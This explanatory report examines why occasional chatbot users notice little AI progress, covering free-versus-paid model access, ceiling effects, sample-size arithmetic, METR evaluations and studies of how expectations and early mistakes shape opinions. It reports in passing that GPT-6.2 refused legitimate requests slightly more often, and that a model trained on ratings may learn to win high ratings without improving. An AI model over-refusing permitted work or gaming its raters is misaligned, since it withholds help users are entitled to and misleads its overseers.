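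According to 凤凰网, Google reported that its free Gemini model, Hydrogen, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at its default setting, against 50 for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon had reached Google's Pro and Ultra subscribers only on 13 October, so by this measure the free model was at most about a month behind when it came out. But the comparison leaves out Gemini 4 Carbon, the model in Google's most expensive plan, and applies only to prompts that the app sends to Hydrogen.

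The capability lag for ChatGPT is harder to work out, because OpenAI compared the previous Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, not an earlier flagship. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model one year behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, would score about 152, slightly above GPT-5. Shumer's description would fit free ChatGPT in late 2026 only if GPT-6 Luna scored no higher than that.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. If Sonnet 5 really is close to Opus 4.8, free Claude users were less than six months behind. But Fable 5.2 completed about five times as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 4.8. Shumer exaggerated the delay, but he may have been right that free users were missing a lot.

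### Agents and restricted models

Agents usually have their own tab or app, so a person can pay for a subscription and never use an agent. ChatGPT has a Chat tab for conversation, Work for producing things like reports and spreadsheets, and Codex for programming, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

The tabs also run different models. In October, Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol in Chat, where GPT-6 Astra was available only through Pro, the most expensive reasoning setting. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex but not in Chat, so a Plus subscriber who used only Chat would have missed GPT-6.1 even though their subscription included it.

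The most independent agents cost much more. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, have their own computer in the cloud, and keep working between conversations. At launch they were available only to some customers on the Pro and Business Premium plans, and not to personal Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. One of the Pro plans costs $200 a month and another $500.

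Free users have some access to agents. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* reported that they could try Work in the desktop app, within limits. On 17 November Google began offering free agent tasks to hundreds of millions of people in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Users who switch the Gemini app from "Chat" to "Task" can ask it to book appointments, manage bills or buy groceries, according to らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), an article from a Japanese AI news site. These people can now try an agent without paying, but they still have to notice the switch and trust Gemini with their email and payment details.

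Some models are unavailable even to people willing to pay. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, the public waited about two months for Fable 5, a model of the same class, and then lost it for nearly three weeks because of the export controls. The US government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Axios reported. During these periods, most frequent users, like occasional ones, could read about the new model but couldn't try it.

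### Free users with new models, and subscribers who see no jump

Access can't be the whole explanation, because the free and paid models perform almost equally well on some everyday questions. In August OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. For every 100 answers from GPT-5.5 Instant that contained a factual error, GPT-5.6 Luna produced about 38 and Sol about 32, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users, who get Luna, therefore received about nine tenths of the improvement that paying users got from Sol. An occasional user who upgraded to Plus to ask such questions would have struggled to notice a difference.

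Subscribers can also get a new release that changes little for them. Schock, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that GPT-6.2 made far fewer factual errors than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported mistakes. Error rates were similar on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones, and GPT-6.2 refused legitimate requests slightly more often. So a subscriber who found GPT-6.2 no better than the previous version could easily have been right.

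Paying does not always change the default model. Sonnet 5 became the default for both free users and Pro subscribers of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Pro subscribers who never switched models were therefore judging the same model as free users.

OpenAI's changes to the free plan offer a way to test how much access matters. In August and again in October, hundreds of millions of people received a newer model without paying or changing their habits. If access is the main reason occasional users are unimpressed, surveys from before and after those dates should show that their opinion of ChatGPT improved.

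Comparing free users with subscribers at a single point in time is much weaker evidence, because the two groups also use AI for different things. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March. Among employed AI users, 38 per cent of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 per cent of those who paid for their own subscription and 76 per cent of those whose employer paid.

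## Why everyday tasks hide most of the gain

An occasional user who gets the best available model may still see little change. If the older model already did a task well, the newer one has little room to do it visibly better, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 98 per cent success rate on the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes, so even a perfect model could have scored only two points higher. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique of the test suite, argues that these tasks therefore add almost no information about how capable the model is.

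Someone who gives a chatbot only short, familiar requests is much like a tester who has only those 82 tasks. How many users this describes depends on what they ask for and how well older models already handled those requests.

### What people ask for

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the largest study of the subject, in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations in 2025. Practical guidance, such as everyday advice and tutoring, made up about 29 per cent of use, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Searching for information had grown from 14 to 24 per cent, while writing had fallen from 36 to 24 per cent. Together, these three categories made up about three quarters of use.

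*ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post about a study of ChatGPT use, reports that non-work messages grew eightfold in the year from June 2024 and reached 73 per cent of the total, while work messages grew by a factor of 3.4. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. The longer people used ChatGPT, the larger the non-work share of their messages became.

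The same three categories still led in 2026. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that making and analysing images and other media had risen to 7.8 per cent of messages since the company released a new image generator in April. People can see at a glance whether a picture has improved, so this may be one of the few everyday uses where a new release is easy to notice.

These figures leave out much of the work that impresses frequent users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts, excludes Codex, and warns that it probably underrepresents technical use. The mix of uses also varies between products and countries. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares the companies' studies and notes that Claude's users do more coding. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a third of the conversations were about writing and 9 per cent were requests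 for technical help. Practical guidance accounted for 14.7 per cent, about half its global share.

Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll from March, found that 80 per cent of AI users had looked up information or asked for recommendations, 59 per cent had written or edited text, and 37 per cent had done data analysis or programming. Only 16 per cent used AI nearly every day, so most of them were occasional users. A sizeable minority of these occasional users had therefore at least tried the kind of task where the gains are largest, though the poll doesn't show how often or with which model.

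A conversation's topic is also a poor guide to its difficulty. "Practical guidance" can mean a recipe or advice on a dispute with a landlord. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, makes the related point that how people use a chatbot matters as much as the subject, because they can add personal details and go back and forth with it.

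User satisfaction is a more direct indication of how much room was left for improvement. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, in the 2025 study, conversations in which people expressed themselves had seven good ratings for each bad one (88 per cent good), while technical help had about two (67 per cent). Even a flawless new model could have raised the first figure by only 12 points, but the second by 33. National Review quotes the study as finding that requests for information or advice were also rated higher than requests to carry out a task, both by users and by an automatic classifier.

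But the classifier's ratings are weak evidence. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when human annotators judged the quality of the same conversations, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Users' own feedback doesn't have this problem, but it measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

### How many tasks it takes to notice

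Suppose a user counts how often each of two versions succeeds. The number of tasks they need to try with each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

If success rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0475, or 0.1375. Dividing by the square of the difference, 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 430 tasks. If success rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the same steps give about 20 tasks. The table converts these task counts into time for someone who asks five questions a week and someone who does 20 tasks every working day.

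| Rise in success | Tasks with each version | Time at 5 a week | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 430 | 86 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 90% to 100% | 71 | 14 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 20% to 60% | 20 | 4 weeks | 0.2 weeks (1 day) |

The occasional user needs that long with the old version and again with the new one, which comes to more than three years in the first row. No version of ChatGPT or Claude now stays current for nearly that long. The middle row shows how much the ceiling limits what a user can notice. Even if the old model succeeded nine times out of ten and the new one never made a mistake, someone with five questions a week would need more than three months with each to be reasonably sure that the new one was better.

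Frequent use helps less than one might expect. Someone who gives a model 20 tasks a day could detect the improvement on everyday questions in about a month, if they had counted the old version's failures. On launch day they would have only about 20 results, too few to show that the new model is much better at everyday questions even if it were perfect. One day is enough to detect the improvement on tasks where the success rate has risen from 20 to 60 per cent.

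Running the same tasks through both versions is more efficient, because only tasks with different results affect the comparison. If the new version fixes half of the old one's failures and introduces no new ones, about 160 tasks are enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. An occasional user would still need 32 weeks to accumulate that many questions, and would have to ask each one twice.

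The formula counts each answer only as a success or a failure, but people also notice speed, tone and how well an answer fits their situation. A professional editor may find that a new model writes better even when both models' drafts are acceptable. A new model also has more room to improve for a demanding reader than for an easily satisfied one.

The improvement in the first row also has some value even if nobody notices it. Someone who asks five questions a week would get about 13 bad answers a year instead of 26.

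### Errors the reader cannot see

The calculation so far assumes that the user recognises every failure. Suppose they ask about medicine or law, which they don't know well, and catch only one error in five. If the true error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, they see it fall from 2 to 1 per cent. To detect that drop, they would need to ask each version about 2,300 questions, which would take nearly nine years per version at five a week.

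Some of the largest everyday gains may come from avoiding errors that users wouldn't notice. In OpenAI's August test on financial, medical and legal prompts, the new free model gave less than half as many answers with factual errors as the previous one. A tenant who doesn't know the correct notice period would probably have found the wrong answer as helpful as the right one.

The same limit applies to answers that contain no outright errors. If a reader can't check either of two explanations of a tax rule, the more thorough one may just look longer. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how AI researchers face this problem when they ask a model to design an experiment or suggest new ideas. Good tests for such work are hard to build, so most researchers probably rely on their daily experience with the models. They can at least see when a proposed experiment needs major changes,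 which a reader from outside the field usually can't.

Even specialists need a lot of help to judge this kind of work consistently. According to Epoch AI, researchers rated arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety for a benchmark called LMCA. They scored each argument on seven dimensions using a detailed rubric, and discussed their large disagreements. Their ratings still varied enough that a model with the best possible judgment would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with those ratings. Most questions people ask a chatbot are less contested, but most users don't have a rubric to help them judge the answers.

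Computer programs are easier to judge from the outside. Someone who cannot read code can still see whether an app opens and does what they asked, though they will miss hidden faults like the payment error in Karpathy's MenuGen. Coding agents benefit because their results are comparatively easy for users to check, and for a computer to check during training.

### Why training favours work that a computer can check

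Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. For code, the program can run tests. In mathematics, it can compare the answer with a known solution or check a formal proof. Because training takes so many attempts, the check has to be fast, use little compute, and be hard to pass without solving the problem.

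Advice about changing jobs can't be checked this way, because people disagree about what good advice is and the outcome may take years to appear. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as another example of work where success is too poorly defined or takes too long to confirm. Developers can ask people or another AI model to rate the answers, but the model being trained may then learn to produce answers that get high ratings without getting better at the task.

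Karpathy's other explanation was that companies concentrate on technical work because business customers pay most for it. The two explanations are hard to separate for programming, which is both valuable and easy to check. The difference between them should show in valuable work that a computer can't easily check, such as architecture or product design, where progress should be slow if ease of checking were the only cause.

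The Remote Labor Index contains this kind of work, and people judge the results. Progress there was slow at first, but in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached an automation rate of 41.3 per cent, up from 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. The lack of an automatic check hinders progress but doesn't stop it, either because companies have found ways to train on such work or because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it.

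### METR's tests of judgment

METR made the same distinction between checkable and uncheckable work after studying agents inside four AI companies in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks "where progress is cheap to verify", such as finding security flaws, making programs faster and rebuilding existing software. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were "significantly weaker" when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate what an adversary would do.

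METR again limited its claim to verifiable tasks for the newest release. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. This qualification limits what a person who mostly asks for advice can conclude from the evaluation.

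Some of the tasks in the results Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The designs were still not useful, presumably because METR's staff need more than a borderline design before they will use one. A researcher who asked each new model for an evaluation and checked only whether they could use it would have seen every model fail and missed the improvement.

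There is little evidence for the conclusion of Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that AI is improving far more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. METR's results show that models are worse at such work, but not that they are improving more slowly at it. On checkable tasks, the time horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, but METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a comparable rate for them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

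OpenAI found a similar gap that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Most people care only about real tasks, so a benchmark of checkable tasks may lead them to expect more than they get.

### Other measurements of uneven progress

A larger benchmark of judgment does show steady improvement. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments or proofs can't settle. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent, so that it never rates two events together as more likely than one of them alone, for example. The rest comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

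Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing as of August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that the best possible score was about 91. This is evidence against the idea that training hasn't improved judgment. But the index can't show whether judgment improved as fast as coding, because its points can't be converted into hours of work or coding scores. It also mostly tests whether models can assess an argument, which is easier to measure than whether they can come up with a good one.

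The models ranked differently on this test than on others. Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many benchmarks, but not on this one. A user who switched to the top model in a coding ranking could have ended up with one that was slightly worse at judging arguments.

Unevenness is harder to find within METR's software tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether models had done better on the types of task expected to suit them. The effects were small, and the only one to reach statistical significance, for tasks that needed only known approaches, barely did so on one measure. The author still thinks AI's abilities are uneven and suggests this may be more noticeable outside METR's suite. That is plausible, because METR chose tasks that a program could score, which leaves out most of the work on which models should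 be weakest.

Checkability doesn't explain all the unevenness either. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave AI models tasks adapted from a standard human intelligence test. In the first round, which tested models from 2024 and earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 99.9th percentile of people on verbal comprehension but at the 10th on reasoning about images. Nearly all the other models scored below the 1st percentile on images.

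The researchers then wrote 428 harder questions and tried them on six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and on several OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. In one pair of tests, models had to work out the weights of shapes from balanced scales. Both versions used the same equations, but one described the scales in words and the other showed them in pictures. Gemini models quickly came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They made even less progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

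All of these questions were multiple choice, so a computer could have checked every answer. The researchers suspect that the models' design favours language, or that the models were trained on too little visual material. Someone who types a problem and someone who photographs it could therefore form different opinions of the same release.

Across all the study's tests, the odds that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question correctly were more than 50 times the odds for 1.5 Flash. If the older model got a question right 10 per cent of the time, multiplying the odds by 50 raises that to 85 per cent. If it already got the question right 98 per cent of the time, the same change cuts failures from one in 50 to about one in 2,500, which hardly anyone would notice.

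### When an occasional user is right to see little gain

Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, emails and quick facts, and can tell when an answer is bad, may be right that recent releases have changed little for them. If the old model already succeeded 90 per cent of the time, a new one can give them at most one more good answer in every ten questions. Their judgment is about as accurate as it can be when based on five questions a week, and a test showing that a new agent can finish a week of programming doesn't contradict it.

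Someone who asks about their medication or their lease is less likely to be right that nothing has changed, even in their own use. They may be getting far fewer wrong answers than they did a year ago without knowing it, because they did not recognise the wrong ones at the time.

Shumer's advice to give the model real work fits the ceiling effect, since harder tasks leave a new model more room to do better. To test this directly, researchers could have occasional users compare an old and a new model without telling them which is which, first on the users' own prompts and then on harder tasks. If the ceiling effect holds, users should struggle to tell the models apart on their own prompts and find it much easier on the harder tasks.

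People's usual tasks also depend on what they think the model can do. In the Ipsos poll, 41 per cent of AI users said they uploaded files or documents for analysis. Some of the rest have no documents that need analysing. Others may have decided some time ago that AI couldn't be trusted with one, and their everyday questions will give them little reason to reconsider.

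## How expectations and early failures shape opinions of a model

Nobody can try a chatbot on everything, so people see a few answers and guess how well it would do on the rest, as they would with a new colleague. This works fairly well with a colleague, because someone who drafts a good contract can usually also add up a bill. An AI model's skill at one task is a less reliable sign of its skill at another, so the guess can be too high or too low, and a person who guesses too low may stop trying the model.

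### Judging a model from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this guessing a formal description. Let b(x | f) be how likely a person thinks it is that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees how f answered a different question, x′, and may revise the estimate to b(x | x′, f). The researchers call this second belief, which depends on both questions and on the answer, the human generalization function. The change in belief is:

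Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

To measure it, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that probably would make them change it, and used more of those.

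Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The trained model predicted that people would revise their belief 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour barely affected what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them doubt the model they were judging. The percentages are only predictions, but on new data the trained model usually identified which pairs of questions had changed people's minds.

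People can also become too confident. In one case, respondents grew more confident that Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, could do basic arithmetic after it correctly worked out a quantity from an economics textbook, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' real performance. GPT-4 ranked first for a user who relies on any answer they think is probably right, but last for a user who insists on 99 per cent confidence. Scores in the second ranking ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so GPT-4's last place means little by itself.

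The respondents saw one answer at a time, whereas real users see many, but more evidence may not be enough to correct the guess. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Why an easy mistake misleads

Suppose an employer has equal numbers of strong and weak applicants for a job that involves maths. On an easy problem, 1 per cent of the strong applicants and 20 per cent of the weak ones fail. If an applicant fails it, the chance that they are strong drops from 50 per cent to about 5. On a hard problem, which half of the strong applicants and 90 per cent of the weak ones fail, a failure lowers the chance only to 36 per cent. The employer is therefore right to judge a failure on the easy problem much more harshly.

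An AI's mistakes might instead be unrelated to what people find hard. If a strong model fails 20 per cent of problems of every kind and a weak one 40 per cent, any failure lowers the chance that the model is strong from 50 to 33 per cent. Someone who judges the AI by the employer's rule will put that chance at 5 per cent after an easy mistake, and so dismiss a model that may well be good.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. To test whether people have it, they used 414 maths problems from an international school test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82 per cent of the problems, while the average person solved 67 per cent. ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems.

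In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. All were paid for accuracy. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants expected ChatGPT's chance of success to fall by about 3 points. Its actual chance of success did not change with the share of people who failed, so participants overestimated ChatGPT on problems that people found easy and underestimated it on those they found hard.

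Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their predictions. By the study's estimates, failing a problem that 10 per cent of people get wrong lowered expectations by about 5 points more than failing one that 80 per cent get wrong. Solving the harder problem raised expectations by about 11 points more than solving the easier one. Raux told MIT IDE, a research centre for the digital economy, that people overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes. This habit can lead one person to dismiss AI over a silly error and another to trust a model with a tax return because it can prove theorems.

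ChatGPT's voice mode and Opus 4.7 both made this kind of mistake on the car-wash question, which is an easy one. A person who gave the same answer would seem seriously confused.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether strange mistakes put people off a real product, Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a useless answer. The researchers showed some of these failures to 905 current or expecting parents. About half saw mistakes that a person might make, and the rest saw equally useless answers that were further from the question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

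Beliefs about Dewey's performance fell 80 per cent more among parents who saw the stranger mistakes. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39 per cent of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Only 1.3 per cent later used Dewey, compared with 3.3 per cent of the other group. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is better evidence. Parents who turned Dewey down missed the chance to learn that its answers were mostly very useful.

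Practice with feedback does not reliably correct the habit. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. Of the participants whose AI had a name and a humanlike manner, only 55 per cent ended up doing this, and 34 per cent gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73 per cent split the work correctly. The groups were small, but the results show that people can watch an AI succeed and fail dozens of times and still conclude that it is better at everything.

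### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a minor mistake that they would forgive in a human adviser. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). But other researchers have found people preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's or accepting it too readily. Much of this work used simple tools that recommend one of a few options, so it may not carry over to chatbots.

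In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 US adults each watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on their group, the tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. Those who bid high enough paid a randomly drawn price and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram.

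People who had seen the tool make one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. A tool that works 90 per cent of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that works half the time is worth 25. The additional errors therefore lowered bids by 6 cents, although they lowered the tool's value by 20. Bids were furthest below the tool's value when it was most reliable. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have written them badly. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

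The result on easy mistakes goes against Dreyfuss and Raux. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen them on complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is, so projection may affect beliefs about a tool more than willingness to pay for it.

Among people who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid significantly less if the errors were on simple diagrams. Their bids were also about 9 cents lower than those of people who follow AI more closely. This would fit the idea that an early, silly failure lowers opinions of a model most among people who know little about AI. But Anthis and colleagues found it in an exploratory subgroup analysis, and how closely people follow AI news may not reflect how much they use AI.

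### One model, three descriptions

Most people have heard something about a model before they try it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects people's opinions by giving them false descriptions of the model they were about to use.

The 162 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific. Each worked with one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, they read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside those of other models from the same company. A third of the participants read about the model they were actually using. Another third read about a better one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5, and the rest read about a worse one.

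Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the chatbot was, and how intelligent. These are the average ratings from before they had used it:

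| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Compared with people given accurate descriptions, those given understated ones expected the model to be much less intelligent, while those given overstated ones expected it to be only slightly more intelligent. If the result applies outside the laboratory, warnings like Shumer's about outdated free versions could lower people's opinion of a free model that is only a few months old.

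After people used the model, the groups' ratings moved closer together, but a difference remained. People given an overstated description lowered their ratings, and people given an understated one raised theirs. Those given an accurate description were also slightly less impressed than they had expected to be.

GPT-5 graded the finished work without considering how the model had been described. Each step up in the actual model, from the weakest to the middle or from the middle to the strongest, raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people. Each step up in the description raised the score by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.276). That p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.38, so the description may have had a modest effect that the study was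 too small to detect.

The description did change how people worked. On the task with initials, people who thought their model was better than it was sent more messages, but shorter ones, such as "try again", and submitted phrases closer to the chatbot's wording. Those who thought their model was weaker than it was wrote longer messages and built on its suggestions more often. They were also the most likely to say the model had exceeded their expectations.

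The quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. People whose work was one standard deviation better changed their rating of the model's usefulness by −0.01 standard deviations and their rating of its intelligence by 0.11, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Changes in opinion were much more closely related to whether the model had met people's expectations (coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence) and whether they had become more confident of doing the tasks with its help (0.47 and 0.36).

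The link with expectations is less informative than it looks, because someone who says that a chatbot fell short of their expectations will naturally also rate it lower than they did at the start. Morabito and colleagues point out that the two measures use different scales and were taken at different times, but they still cover nearly the same thing. Participants saw only their own results, which may explain the lack of a link with quality. A person using GPT-3.5 had no way of knowing what GPT-5 would have written.

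Noisy scores could also fail to predict people's opinions of a model even if people do respond to quality. When three people graded a sample of the work, their scores correlated at only 0.30 with one another, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at about the same level. For work made with the GPT models, the correlation was 0.18, which could be due to chance. The scores still separated strong models from weak ones, so they were not pure noise.

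How often participants used chatbots made no measurable difference to how much the descriptions influenced their expectations or changed their opinions. This counts against the simple view that marketing sways occasional users but not frequent ones. But the estimates are imprecise. For the effect on expected intelligence, the interaction with frequency of use was −0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.14, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. The researchers also asked only about chatbot use in general, and someone who had worked with GPT-5 every day for months might have recognised GPT-3.5 within minutes, however it was described.

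Each person took part in only one session, so the remaining gap might disappear after a week of use or last for months. The tasks always came in the same order, and the strongest effects appeared in the last one. Descriptions may therefore matter most for open-ended work, or their influence may build up over time. The newest model dates from August 2025, and no participant used an agent. Descriptions presumably matter less when one model finishes a four-hour job and another fails than they do for a short task like writing a joke about initials.

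### The reception of GPT-5

Expectations for GPT-5 were unusually high when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, people had used the name "GPT-5" since GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mean the whole next generation of AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of being "scared" of what the model could do and called it a "PhD-level expert" at the launch. A researcher quoted by Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, expected the model to be better than its predecessors but called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting".

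Several publications concluded that AI progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected examples from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times, and argued that these publications had used the wrong comparison. People remembered GPT-4 as a huge advance on models years older, but compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old.

GPT-5 was close to the trend when measured from GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated from METR's data that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. By METR's estimate, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, they should have grown by a factor of about 23 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 39 in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that AI's ability to work alone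 on software might recently have been growing faster than the long-term trend.

But many people had already seen most of that improvement. OpenAI had released o3 in April, and GPT-5's horizon was only about one and a half times as long. Users who had kept up with every model therefore had the most reason to be underwhelmed. Wildeford's *GPT-5* called the release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* noted that progress had felt slow for a while because releases were frequent and each step was smaller, although GPT-5 took first place in every category of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes.

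Comparing GPT-5 with o3 is a fair way to judge how much one release added, but a poor way to judge whether progress has slowed since 2023, because it leaves out the models released between then and o3. Forecasters also use releases to check their own predictions, and for them disappointment relative to expectations can be the correct response. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) correctly responded this way when it judged fast automation of AI research less likely than before, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually rapid progress that its author had thought quite possible.

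GPT-5's launch also had practical problems. The software that chose between its quick and reasoning models broke down for several hours on launch day, and Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described a wave of customer complaints over the following weekend, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o. People who found GPT-5 worse than what they had before may have been describing their experience accurately. The episode therefore can't show how much of the bad reception came from the hype, an effect that Morabito and colleagues' experiment could isolate.

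### Never retesting and retesting with a fixed expectation

A person can keep underestimating AI because they never try a newer model, or because they try one and judge it by what they already believe.

Someone who never retests an AI can't correct a wrong belief about it. In a mathematical model of how people decide which tasks to give an AI, Dreyfuss and Raux proved that using it for nothing is always a stable outcome, because people who never use the AI never see a result that contradicts their pessimism. When they let the AI improve over time, projection delayed adoption. After adopting it, people used it for too much, including tasks that humans still did better.

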